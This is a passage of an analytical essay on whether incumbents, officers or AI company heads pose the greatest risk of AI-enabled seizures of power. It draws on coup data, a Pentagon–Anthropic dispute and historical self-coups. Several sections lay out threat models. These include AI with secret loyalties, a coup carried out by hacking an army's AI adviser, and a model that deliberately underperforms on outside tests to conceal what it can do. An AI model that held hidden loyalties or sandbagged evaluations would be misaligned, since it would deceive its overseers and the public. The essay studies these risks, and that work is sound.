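4. Reversing the changes that the model attributes to the period since 2000 gives about 0.1 takeovers and 1.3 removals for the earlier decades.

The pre-2000 takeover rate is too low as a historical count. Brownlee and Miao's data contain around 3,100 democratic country-years before 2000, so a rate of 0.1 per 100 country-years implies only three or four takeovers, and they name three themselves, by Hitler, Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Fujimori. The rate is probably low because the model also adjusts for differences such as national income. But even if the true rate was five times higher, coups would still have been the greater danger before 2000.

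Brownlee and Miao divide their data at 2000, but most accounts date the shift to the end of the Cold War. Bermeo's list of successful coups in democracies, which divides at 1989, also shows a decline. The yearly number fell by about a quarter after that date, and the risk to each democracy fell by more because democracies became much more numerous.

These rates count only democracies that ended, and the comparison changes if failed attempts are included. About half of all coups fail, so ten successful coups imply around 20 attempts, or 0.8 per 100 country-years. If the 22 cases of serious backsliding that democracy survived are counted as attempts by incumbents, along with the 18 or more takeovers, the total is at least 40 attempts, or 1.6 per 100 country-years, twice the rate for coups.

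| Per 100 democratic country-years | Before 2000 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies ended by coup or occupation | about 1.3 | at most 0.4 |
| Democracies ended by the incumbent | at least 0.1 | at least 0.7 |
| Attempts from outside | about 2.6 | about 0.8 |
| Attempts by incumbents, including survived backsliding | no comparable figure | about 1.6 |

By this count, incumbents also succeed only about as often as coups do, ending democracy in 18 of 40 cases, or 45 percent. The estimate is crude, because it treats every serious fall in a country's democracy score as an attempt by its leader to escape control, and some leaders may have had no such aim. But it suggests that the 77 percent in Qi's data is high partly because that dataset leaves out incumbents who pushed for more power within their term and lost.

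The first premise is therefore true of twenty-first-century democracies if gradual aggrandizement counts. If only sudden self-coups count, it is probably false even for these democracies. Bermeo's lists for the years after 1989 contain more than twice as many successful coups in democracies as self-coups.

### Rich democracies

Apart from China, the countries whose heads of state are most likely to have access to the most advanced AI are rich, and national income is the best predictor of whether a democracy lasts. Brownlee and Miao estimate that a democracy's chance of surviving for twenty years is a little over one in three when income per person is $1,000, 60 percent at $5,000, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000. The yearly risk of breakdown falls from about 5 percent in the poorest group to about 0.15 percent in the richest. At the lower rate, forty rich democracies would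 have about one breakdown every sixteen years.

In 1997, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi observed that no democracy with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975 had ever fallen, and political scientists often use that income as a threshold. Brownlee and Miao put it at $16,374 in 2017 prices, excluding oil income, and find no successful military coup above it between 2000 and 2019. Incumbents did end democracy in Turkey, where income per person was 70 percent above the threshold. The Maldives is a doubtful second case, on the borderline between a takeover and a removal. The opposition deposed the president irregularly in 2012, during a power struggle that had already ruptured the country's young democracy.

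Incumbents therefore rank first in rich democracies too, but that ranking rests on one or two cases. Failed attempts add a few more. Soldiers tried to overthrow Erdoğan in 2016, Yoon's martial law lasted only hours, and Trump belongs on the list if the Cline Center is right about him. Counting Trump, three leaders tried to escape control, one of them successfully, and there was one failed coup. These are too few events for a reliable rate, and adding or dropping a single case changes the comparison.

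The count depends heavily on how Hungary is classified. Its income is well above the threshold, and Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) rated it an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds elections too unfair to be democratic. Brownlee and Miao did not treat it as a breakdown, and remarked that only one major research team had given it that label. Counting Hungary as a breakdown would raise the number of clear cases above the threshold from one to two, both carried out by incumbents. Rich democracies would then look less secure, and the view that incumbents are the main danger to them would have more support.

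The 97 percent estimate is also weak because rich countries have had so few breakdowns. Their risk is therefore inferred largely from how risk falls as income rises among poorer countries. The estimate also doesn't explain why higher income protects democracies. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025), a review of what helps democracies withstand such leaders, draws on Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's argument that economic development creates centres of wealth and power independent of the state, which makes it harder for any leader to monopolize control.

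Oil wealth gives no such protection, because a small group can control it. If most of a country's income came to depend on a few AI systems, it might resemble a petrostate more than past rich democracies, and its high income would be less reassuring. Coups are also less closely linked to poverty than people often suppose. Chin and colleagues found that poverty predicts coups that change the whole regime but not coups in which the ruling group only replaces its leader.

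### Backsliding that democracies survived

Brownlee and Miao argue that commentators have exaggerated the danger. Of the 30 cases of serious backsliding they identified between 2000 and 2019, 22 did not end in breakdown. They conclude that backsliding is a "generally nonfatal ailment" and that competition between parties tends to defeat would-be autocrats. To rule indefinitely, an incumbent needs a coalition large enough to overcome everyone this would shut out, including some former supporters.

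Other researchers report much higher failure rates. In a V-Dem working paper that Brownlee and Miao cite, Vanessa Boese and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of democracies that began to backslide eventually broke down. Kaufman lists 24 backsliding democracies and reports that 12 became electoral autocracies. Estimates of the share of backsliding democracies that fail range from about a quarter to more than two-thirds, depending on the list.

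Differences in method explain most of this spread. Boese and colleagues start in 1900, so they include the many European democracies that collapsed between the world wars. They also follow each episode to its end, whereas Brownlee and Miao stop at 2019 and count a democracy that was still declining then as a survivor. Kaufman uses V-Dem's stricter threshold for democracy, so he counts India, Hungary and Serbia as failures. His 12 include Zambia and North Macedonia, where voters or the opposition later removed the incumbent.

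Brownlee and Miao's finding that most backsliding is harmless is less reassuring because their measure gave no advance sign of most takeovers by incumbents. They define serious backsliding as a fall of at least 0.1 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, and at least 11 of the takeovers happened without such a fall beforehand. Some of these leaders may have moved too fast for a yearly index, while others probably governed democracies so weak that a small decline was enough to end them.

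Brownlee and Miao's argument is still a good reply to anyone who treats each attack on a court as the beginning of a dictatorship, but it does less to answer the concern about AI. They point out that party competition restrains incumbents where large-scale repression is "off the table" and voting decides who governs. A leader with loyal military AI might be able to carry out such repression without soldiers, and democracies' record of survival since 2000 comes from a period when leaders did not have that option.

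### Whether there is a decline to explain

There is also a more basic doubt about the trend itself. Kaufman collects figures that show only a modest fall in the number of democracies. Freedom House, which rates political rights, counted 90 "free" countries in 2013 and 84 in 2023. V-Dem's count of democracies fell from 96 to 90 between 2016 and 2022. The share of countries that are liberal democracies, which have strong courts and legislatures as well as fair elections, fell from 24 to 19 percent after 2010, but the share that are democracies of any kind stayed near its all-time high.

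Even these declines are measured partly by experts' ratings. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared such ratings with indicators that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in those indicators over the past decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of news coverage of a few prominent countries. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) cite their work in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* when they call it an open question whether democratization is now less frequent than backsliding.

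Qi's account of Africa gives some support to this scepticism. Attempts to evade term limits became more common there after 1991, but mainly because many countries first adopted such limits in the 1990s. A count of attempts by incumbents can therefore rise because there are more rules for them to break. Changes of leader have also become more frequent, so overall compliance has improved even as violations have risen.

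Objective indicators have their own weakness. They can miss aggrandizement, because a leader who rewrites the electoral rules or takes over the broadcasters will try to keep the visible signs of democracy in place. Elections still happen on schedule, and the incumbent might even lose one. But Little and Meng's evidence still counts against the view that aggrandizement works well, because a leader who tilts an election and loses anyway has not escaped the voters' control.

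The dispute over whether democracy is declining globally only partly weakens the comparison of incumbents with soldiers. Coups are visible events with dates, so the evidence that they have declined doesn't depend on experts' impressions. Democracy could also be stable overall while incumbents replaced soldiers as the main cause of the breakdowns that still occur, which is roughly what Brownlee and Miao find. The evidence for a rise in takeovers by incumbents is weaker, because researchers have to decide when each one began and who drove it.

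Kaufman compares two lists that show how hard it is to date backsliding. One, by Stephan Haggard and Kaufman himself, dates it in Hungary from 2011 to 2017, while the other, by Susan Stokes, dates it from 2009 to 2022. For Poland the periods are 2016 to 2017 and 2015 to 2022. The two lists are nearly identical if one counts countries, but if one counts years spent backsliding, the danger appears several times greater on one list than on the other. Some periods also begin before the leader usually blamed took office. Stokes's period for Hungary starts a year before Viktor Orbán returned to power, and both lists start Brazil's in 2017, two years before Jair Bolsonaro became president. The starting year may only mark the last good score before a decline, but it is a poor guide to how much of the decline an incumbent caused.

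### How often incumbents end up unchecked

The argument about AI concerns unchecked power, and most attempts by incumbents to extend their power fall far short of that. Brownlee and Miao cite Kurt Weyland's finding that only six of thirty populist leaders in Europe and the Americas had destroyed democracy. They also cite Christopher Carothers, who followed 35 competitive authoritarian regimes, where the opposition can contest elections but the government cheats heavily. By 2018, more than half had become democracies, and fewer than a fifth had come under single-party rule by one dictator.

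To reach unchecked power, an incumbent must try, succeed in ending democracy, and then remove the remaining limits, so the chance that he reaches it is the product of the chances of these three steps. If Carothers's fifth applied to the takeovers estimated above, the rate per 100 country-years would fall from 0.7 takeovers to fewer than 0.15 that lead to rule by one person, or at most one in about 700 democratic country-years. His regimes were a different group from the democracies in that estimate, so this only indicates how much smaller the final number is likely to be than the number of attempts.

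Formal models help explain why attempts are frequent and their effects often limited. In the model that Grillo and colleagues use to organize the research, an incumbent chooses how far to go in weakening democratic institutions, and a restrainer, such as a court or an opposition party, decides whether to resist. Resisting means a loss of *c* for the restrainer and defeats the move with probability *q*, while an unresisted move always succeeds. If the move would do the restrainer harm *H*, resisting is worthwhile only when *q* × *H* is greater than *c*. Small moves therefore tend to go unresisted, and a count of successes will include many of them. Their effects can still add up, because each move can weaken the restrainer and reduce *q* for the next.

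Coups can give their leaders unchecked power at once, but that power often does not stay unchecked. Qi compares countries' scores on Polity, a scale from autocracy to democracy, before and after each kind of event. After a coup the score drops sharply and typically returns to its earlier level within two years, whereas after an autocoup it stays down. This comparison makes the recovery after coups look better than it is, because most coups happen in dictatorships, where a return to the earlier score is not much of a recovery. Qi also finds that leaders who extended their own terms did not stay in power significantly longer than leaders who came in by coup, once very short tenures are excluded. Regime type affected how long leaders stayed more than the way they got or kept power.

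The relevant frequency also depends on whether the aim is to decide which kind of event to prevent or which person to watch. In Qi's figures for democracies, incumbents made 30 of 129 attempts, or 23 percent. But a country has one incumbent at a time and many officers and officials who could plot against him, each of whom poses a tiny risk. An incumbent is therefore by far the most likely single person to try, even in the decades when coups were the more common threat. This per-person comparison supports the focus on sitting leaders more clearly than the totals do, and it does not depend on counting slow takeovers.

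The same calculation can't compare the risk from a president with the risk from the head of an AI company. The arms manufacturers in Davidson's comparison lacked the means to stage a coup, so their record gives little indication of what a company leader would do with an army that needed no human soldiers.

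## What AI would give a sitting leader and what it would give rivals

The second premise is that AI helps incumbents more than it helps their rivals. Data on past coups can't test this premise, because it concerns AI far more capable than anything past leaders had. But Davidson and his co-authors base it on several separate advantages, and what governments and AI developers did in 2025 and 2026 provides some evidence on most of them. The incumbent's advantages over opposition parties and generals hold up better than those over the companies that build the AI.

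### Command and purchasing

A head of state who wants obedient AI can begin by claiming a right to it. In the AXRP interview, Davidson imagines a president arguing that military drones have never checked whether an order is legal, and that AI-controlled weapons shouldn't have to either. The argument has some basis because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, today's military AI systems are designed to follow instructions, and human operators answer for their legality. Filan added that some American lawyers defend a "unitary executive theory", which gives the president personal control of the whole executive branch. Davidson replied that under the US Constitution, the armed forces are plainly meant to serve the Constitution itself. But its drafters did not have robot armies in mind, and he wasn't confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid an army loyal to the president.

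Formal authority also helps a leader whose opponents have equally good AI. The opponents' systems can analyse and recommend, but they can't issue orders on behalf of a government department or run on government-owned robots.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly tested the US government's purchasing power. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the Pentagon wanted access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes and barred its products from the department's contracts. Anthropic sued over both decisions.

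*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington ruled against the company, upholding the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the same facts could lead to both outcomes. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, and the Pentagon has stopped using its products.

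The Washington majority's reasoning bears most on singular loyalty. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on reports that Claude would not answer some questions from an agency's researchers, and that the company had called a possible military operation a breach of its terms of use. They found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. On that reasoning, a developer that trained a military model to refuse unlawful orders might also look like a security risk, though the court did not consider such a case.

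The Pentagon could avoid a supplier's terms of service by dropping the supplier. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that such terms would restrain governments, because a government can't change them on its own.

Still, excluding a company is a weaker power than compelling it. Anthropic lost a customer but kept its restrictions. A president gets an obedient system only if another capable developer agrees to provide one, and even a contract for "all lawful uses" limits the user to what the law allows, which is far short of singular loyalty. The strength of this objection depends on the market. Davidson thinks that a few competing companies would struggle to refuse a determined government, and the Pentagon dispute suggests that he is right about a company that refuses alone.

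### Acting in plain sight

Davidson thinks a president might have an easier path than a company head, mainly because the president can do everything "in plain sight". In the AXRP interview, Davidson guesses that until quite late in the development of very advanced AI, a company considering building a secret loyalty into its AI would conclude that it might well get caught. A president has nothing comparable to hide, and can defeat opponents over one step before taking the next.

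A president can also recover from a failure more easily than the company can. If someone exposes the company's secret, its whole plan collapses. A president who loses one argument in court or in the legislature can accept the result and try something else, as the Pentagon could after losing in California. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, observes that the government only had to win once to create risks for everyone involved.

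But openness also warns the opposition. Anthropic could sue because it knew what the Pentagon had done and why. Davidson himself expects people to object that a president with a loyal robot army could stage a coup. His scenario continues only because the president has enough supporters and a record of punishing critics. The argument therefore assumes a leader who is already winning most of his political disputes.

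Acting in plain sight is an advantage only when a leader openly demands AI systems that obey him. Other routes to power depend on secrecy. In the executive coup that Davidson and colleagues imagine, the head of state attacks his own country's infrastructure and lets a foreign power take the blame. In another of their scenarios, a president hacks his own army's AI systems. Exposure could ruin either leader.

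Company heads can do a lot openly too. Davidson complained that Elon Musk had changed the instructions of Grok, his company's chatbot, in a "totally shameless way" to promote political views he liked. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company uses a monopoly on AI to outgrow the rest of the economy and buys control of most of the country's resources without breaking the law. They don't say how plausible this is.

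### Fewer officials to win over

An elected leader who wants to dismantle checks needs the support of many people, which limits what he can do. Davidson told AXRP that such leaders find it hard to grab power brazenly because they need an ideology and justifications their supporters can accept. A leader who could hand those people's work to AI would need a smaller coalition and fewer justifications. Davidson and colleagues consider replacing people with AI especially concerning in offices meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

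No government has yet replaced its civil service with AI, but officials can stop acting as a check while still in their jobs. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, from conception to current use. It finds that users' poor compliance with the rules often made human oversight meaningless, and it uses the term "symbolic safeguards" for procedures like these that exist but are not really enforced. Centralized systems under executive control, particularly in the military and security services, often escaped formal oversight altogether.

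This is evidence that AI can weaken oversight, but it doesn't show that a leader needs fewer people. Someone still has to buy, configure and maintain the systems. Davidson thinks the staff who procure military AI and set up its software could tamper with its loyalties more easily than the commanders who use it. A leader might therefore end up depending on a few dozen specialists who are hard to replace instead of thousands of easily replaced officials.

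A more serious objection is that AI labour is worth most to whoever lacks human labour. A president already has a civil service and an army, although they may refuse some orders. The head of an AI company has neither, so a technology that makes soldiers and officials unnecessary removes a larger obstacle for the company than for the president. The technology helps sitting leaders more only if they can decide whose AI the state uses.

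### Surveillance

Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full. Davidson and colleagues argue that cheap AI labour would let leaders do so. For example, a tax office that could audit everybody could also look hardest at the president's critics. Each audit might be legal on its own, which makes this kind of selective enforcement well suited to executive aggrandizement.

This is the claimed advantage with the most evidence from systems already in use. Sania and colleagues studied six such systems, including automated licence plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. The features that made abuse possible included pooling administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, gaps in regulation, and encoding traits that identify vulnerable groups. Sania and colleagues had expected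 these features to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in different combinations.

Sania and colleagues chose six cases that involved AI and had enough public documentation in English, and did not compare them with systems that caused no such problems. The cases can show how surveillance technology weakens accountability, but not how often it does. They also did not examine whether the technology kept any leader in office longer.

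Not every such system serves the head of state. Some are fragmented, with responsibility divided among developers, administrators and users. Sania and colleagues consider these a neglected danger because no one is clearly accountable for them, but divided control also makes them harder for a national leader to use for his own purposes. A sitting leader still has an advantage over domestic rivals. An opposition party can buy the same chatbot as the government, but it doesn't have the government's tax records, police databases or legal power to scan faces in the street.

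### Persuasion

In Davidson and colleagues' executive coup scenario, the head of state wins landslides with precisely targeted messages. When they published it in April 2025, there was little evidence that AI could out-argue skilled people. Davidson's optimism about AI persuasion relied partly on an unpublished Reddit experiment that he only half remembered.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of them chatted by text about a British policy question with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change in a control group that chatted with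 an AI about something neutral.

The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for random members of the public and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics, done paid research and competed for bonuses. They reached 9.7 after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their position. In a separate experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years.

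The advantage came largely from volume. The AI wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

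How much this would help a leader depends on how long the effect lasts. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also vanished. This fading is the best reason to doubt the landslides in the scenario, but it isn't decisive, because a campaign only needs its effect to last until election day, and nobody has measured what repeated conversations would do. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't measure votes, and their participants were paid volunteers, whereas few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a government chatbot for free.

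The results also don't favour incumbents in particular. The researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that an opposition party could use as easily as a government, and they suggest that cheap persuasion could even help small campaigns against rich ones. A leader would gain an edge only through exclusive access to better models or by reaching more people, as a leader who already controls the broadcasters can. The number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

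They add that when both sides have equally good AI, power could shift to the companies that supply it, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. The companies would then be rivals of the president, with an advantage that doesn't depend on secret access.

### Legal and strategic advice

AI could also help leaders find legal loopholes, choose which opponents to sue, and decide which checks on their power to attack first. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why this might help a government more than its opponents. The Pentagon relied on two statutes and needed only one to work. A government can search thousands of statutes for powers it might use, and AI would make that search easier, while opponents have to respond to whatever the government finds.

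Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could make such arguments to military AI. If its developers trained it to follow the letter of the law, a leader with better AI advisers might find a reading of the law that the AI would accept but human officers would dismiss as absurd.

There is little evidence yet that AI gives any leader this kind of help. Davidson told AXRP in 2025 that he expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, because developers can't easily check whether a political plan was good. Legal analysis is easier to check, but opponents can use AI for it too, and judges make the decisions. Human lawyers were enough to win Anthropic's case in California.

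### Revenue and accountability

Governments that rely on oil or minerals for revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens than governments that rely on taxes. Political scientists call this the resource curse. The usual explanation is that a ruler who needs people's taxes has a reason to keep them prosperous and listen to their complaints, and oil revenue weakens that reason. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI could have the same effect.

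Their argument has three steps. First, AI takes over much of the paid work that people do now. About half of world income, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to human labour, and they think a similar share might eventually go to AI labour instead. Second, governments replace the lost taxes on wages with taxes on AI projects. Third, leaders lose their economic incentive to make sure citizens prosper, and citizens lose some of their power to resist, including the power to strike.

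The argument can't be tested yet because no government lives mainly on AI revenue, so it depends on an analogy with oil. That analogy can't be applied mechanically, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The curse seems likely to be worse where accountability is already weak.

The analogy with oil also fails because an AI company, unlike an oil field, can threaten to leave or withhold its output. A president whose budget came from two or three such companies would depend less on millions of taxpayers and more on a few executives, who would become a new kind of veto player. He could escape this dependence only by bringing the companies under state control. The money would also go to whoever held the office, so it would strengthen the next president as much as the current one.

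### Current systems and the ones the argument assumes

The evidence above concerns AI that identifies faces and number plates, answers questions and argues well in text. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and robots that can replace soldiers. They estimate that a leading company could run millions or even billions of copies of such AI by 2030 if it used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that this might fall below $1 with mass production.

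Among those skills, the studies above show AI ahead of human experts only at persuasion, and only in text. According to the April 2025 paper, AI was then too limited to give significant help with a coup, and hidden loyalties in existing systems were crude and easy to find. AI has improved a great deal since then, but neither the Pentagon dispute nor the surveillance systems involved anything like an army without soldiers. Current evidence therefore supports the claim that incumbents can use AI to watch people and weaken oversight much more than the claim that they could use it to rule by force.

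### From exclusive access to open loyalty

A president with exclusive access to the best AI would still need a way to turn its advice into control. Davidson thinks the most obvious use of that access is to ask the AI how to get systems loyal only to the president into the army and the civil service.

A leader would also benefit from being able to predict whether those systems would obey him in a coup. Coup plotters today must guess which officers will join them, and a wrong guess can be fatal. Davidson and colleagues expect similar uncertainty about AI, because armies are unlikely to buy systems trained to take part in coups. Armies are more likely to buy systems whose training never dealt with coups, and which might or might not follow an order to join one. A leader who could predict their behavior better than anyone else would face much less risk.

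Exclusive access could therefore help a leader get loyal systems, but he might get them without it. In Davidson's example, tension with China leads the United States to automate its forces quickly, the president insists that the military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and he wins the political fight. Once the robots are in place, nobody else can install different software on them, so opponents with equally good AI cannot use it to run those forces.

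Davidson told AXRP that a leader might need only a tenth of the forces to be loyal, if the rest were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that coups succeed when soldiers come to believe that everyone else has already accepted them. A small loyal force that met no resistance could create that belief. A cautious-sounding rule that keeps military AI out of constitutional disputes could therefore help whoever controlled the few systems that did not follow it.

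The weak point is the political fight, because the president needs a supplier willing to build the systems, a military willing to buy them, and courts and a legislature that let it happen. Davidson's claim is therefore best understood as a conditional one, that if a country automates its army under one person's command, that person needs no further technological advantage.

### The case for company heads

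Company heads have a simpler advantage, since their companies have the best models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them and might increasingly stay there. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research has a reason not to sell it to competitors, and the gains could compound until competitors find it very hard to catch up. They found almost no rules on how companies use such systems internally, and they warn that a company could accumulate power this way without the public noticing.

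In 2024, an AI company could already have a model months before the public did. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March of that year and released it in June. A few months matter little when progress is slow, but Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress within four months. A company four months ahead would then have a lead like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page.

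A company head could also hide this lead. In April 2025 no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately perform badly on outside tests. A president would have to learn the capability existed before he could demand it.

This is a strong case that company heads are at least as dangerous, and it considerably weakens the second premise. The main gap in it is the step from having powerful AI to having armed force, since a company has no lawful claim on an army.

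### Head of state, senior officer and company head

| | Head of state | Senior officer | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful authority | Often formal command of the armed forces, and control of government purchasing, within limits set by law | Command of some forces, usually under civilian control | None over the state; wide power inside the company |
| Access to the best models | Must buy it, demand it or take over a project | Whatever the military has bought, sometimes with special clearance | By default, often months before the public |
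| Need for secrecy | Low when demanding obedient systems; high when hacking or staging a crisis | High until the attempt begins | High for hidden loyalties or private weapons; low for legal growth and influence |
| People required | Many officials and soldiers today; fewer if AI replaces them | Sometimes few to act, but the rest of the army must stand aside | A few developers, or perhaps none if AI does the work |
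| If discovered | Lawsuits, legislation or electoral defeat, often one step at a time | Probably arrest, if loyal forces move in time | Probably loss of contracts, prosecution and the end of the plan |

The senior officer is weakest on most rows, though some past coups needed few people. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 troops who removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. An officer can't openly ask for robots that obey him over the president, and he usually has access only to the AI that the military has bought. In their one scenario about officers, a group hacks an AI adviser that most of the army uses and has it tell every unit that the coup has already succeeded. That plan works only if the army relies heavily on a single system.

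Neither presidents nor company heads have a clear advantage in the table. A president has authority but must acquire the technology, while a company head has the technology but must acquire authority or do without it. They may be most dangerous when they cooperate, though much of the literature on AI-enabled coups treats them as rivals. A president who wanted obedient systems could offer contracts to an executive who would supply them, and neither would need to hide the deal completely.

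Timing may matter as much as any row in the table. Company heads would have the most capable systems first, while a president's strongest advantage is lawful command, which is little use for a self-coup until robots can replace soldiers and the army has bought enough of them. But Davidson also expects that giving AI undetectable loyalties will remain difficult until AI is very advanced, which would delay the company's best route to armed force. Whether armies automate before AI can hide a loyalty well is therefore important for comparing presidents with company heads, but he gives no dates for either development.

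## Who stopped sudden self-coups, and who let them pass

The third premise, that the checks on incumbents would weaken, depends on what those checks have been. They are easiest to see in sudden self-coups, because the record usually shows who obeyed the president and who didn't. Of the six attempts in the table, the first two succeeded.

| Leader | What he ordered | Who had to obey | Who refused, and when | What probably decided it |
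|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimori, Peru, April 1992 | Close Congress, suspend the constitution, dismiss senior judges | The army | No armed body | Army support and public approval |
| Saied, Tunisia, July 2021 | Freeze parliament, dismiss the prime minister | The army | No armed body | An obedient army, public approval and no constitutional court |
| Serrano, Guatemala, May 1993 | Close Congress, suspend parts of the constitution, call elections | The army and the electoral board | The constitutional court and electoral board first, then part of the army | A court ruling and public opposition, which helped split the army |
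| Castillo, Peru, December 2022 | Dissolve Congress, rule by decree, reorganize the courts | The army, police and ministers | Nearly everyone, within about two hours | The army and police refused, and Congress removed him |
| Bolsonaro, Brazil, late 2022 | Nothing in public; he discussed a decree to overturn his election defeat | The three service commanders | The army and air force commanders, in private | Refusal before any public order |
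| Yoon, South Korea, December 2024 | Impose martial law, send troops to parliament, arrest politicians | The army and police | Citizens and lawmakers that night; some officers held back | Parliament voted before soldiers could stop it |

### Two armies that obeyed

Fujimori's party held only a handful of seats in Congress when he became president in 1990. He inherited an economic crisis and a war against the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path. When he demanded extraordinary powers to fight terrorism, Congress resisted. On 5 April 1992 he closed it, and the army surrounded the building with tanks and kept lawmakers out (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022, *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*).

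Fujimori said he had to choose between letting Peru slide into anarchy and giving the state the means to defeat terrorism. According to *Presidential Coups d'État and Regime Change* (Cameron 1998), the parliamentary record shows that legislators were asking for much less than he claimed. They wanted him to justify his decrees to Congress and treat emergency decrees as temporary.

Foreign governments pressed Fujimori to restore elected institutions, and he agreed to hold elections for a new Congress in November 1992. The new Congress drafted a constitution with a stronger presidency, which voters approved in 1993, and Fujimori won re-election in 1995. The army also benefited. In his 2022 essay *The Dilemmas of Democratization in the Andes*, Cameron writes that Fujimori had allied himself with the most ruthless elements of the armed forces and sought to guarantee their impunity as well as his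 own. When Cameron wrote his earlier paper, the Congress elected in 1995 had not investigated a single case of wrongdoing by the executive or the armed forces.

Kais Saied, a constitutional scholar, won Tunisia's presidency in 2019 without a party behind him. On 25 July 2021 he froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister, and soldiers barred the parliament's gates. He cited an article of the constitution that allowed exceptional measures in an emergency but also required parliament to stay in session. The constitution provided for a court that could have ruled on the dispute, but it was never formed because politicians hadn't agreed on its members. Crowds celebrated in the streets that night. Saied later rewrote the constitution, and Asia Times noted that he was still in power more than three years afterwards.

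In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Grewal (2024) gives two reasons why Tunisia's army obeyed Saied. First, earlier presidents had neglected the army, so even modest favours from him mattered a lot. Before July 2021, he made a military doctor minister of health, put the army in charge of the response to Covid-19 and promoted senior officers to ranks they had rarely held. Second, the officers had learned to stay out of politics and leave decisions to civilians. One general told Grewal that calling Saied's order unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena".

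Peru's army had no such habit of deference, having governed the country from 1968 to 1980. It was also fighting a war and had a record to protect. The two armies therefore obeyed for partly different reasons, but both presidents offered their officers something, and Saied at least had begun to do so before he acted.

### Guatemala, a year after Peru

Jorge Serrano's attempt in Guatemala is the best available comparison with Fujimori's because he copied it. Both men had won run-off elections at the start of the 1990s without gaining control of Congress. Serrano first used discretionary spending to buy legislators' support, but they kept demanding more and began to threaten him with impeachment if he refused. He was also under investigation for corruption. On 25 May 1993 he closed Congress, suspended parts of the constitution, declared emergency rule and called new elections.

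Serrano's self-coup failed within a week. According to Cameron, the constitutional court challenged the legality of his decree, the electoral board refused to call the elections, the army split, civic groups mobilized and foreign pressure grew. Serrano went into exile, and the country's human rights ombudsman became interim president.

The most immediate difference behind the two outcomes was how each army responded. Peru's army backed Fujimori, while Guatemala's split. The armies' histories don't explain why Guatemala's split. Both had recently governed their countries and were fighting guerrillas, so both had reasons to prefer a president who would scrutinize them little.

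The courts partly explain why Fujimori's coup succeeded and Serrano's failed. Fujimori dismissed Peru's senior judges at the outset and the army backed him, so no court could effectively rule against him. Serrano also tried to dissolve the constitutional court, but its judges met anyway, declared his decree void and ordered the ministers of defence and the interior to enforce their ruling. This gave officers who disliked the coup a lawful reason to oppose it. The electoral board's refusal also hurt Serrano, because his plan, like Fujimori's, relied on early elections to make the new order look legitimate.

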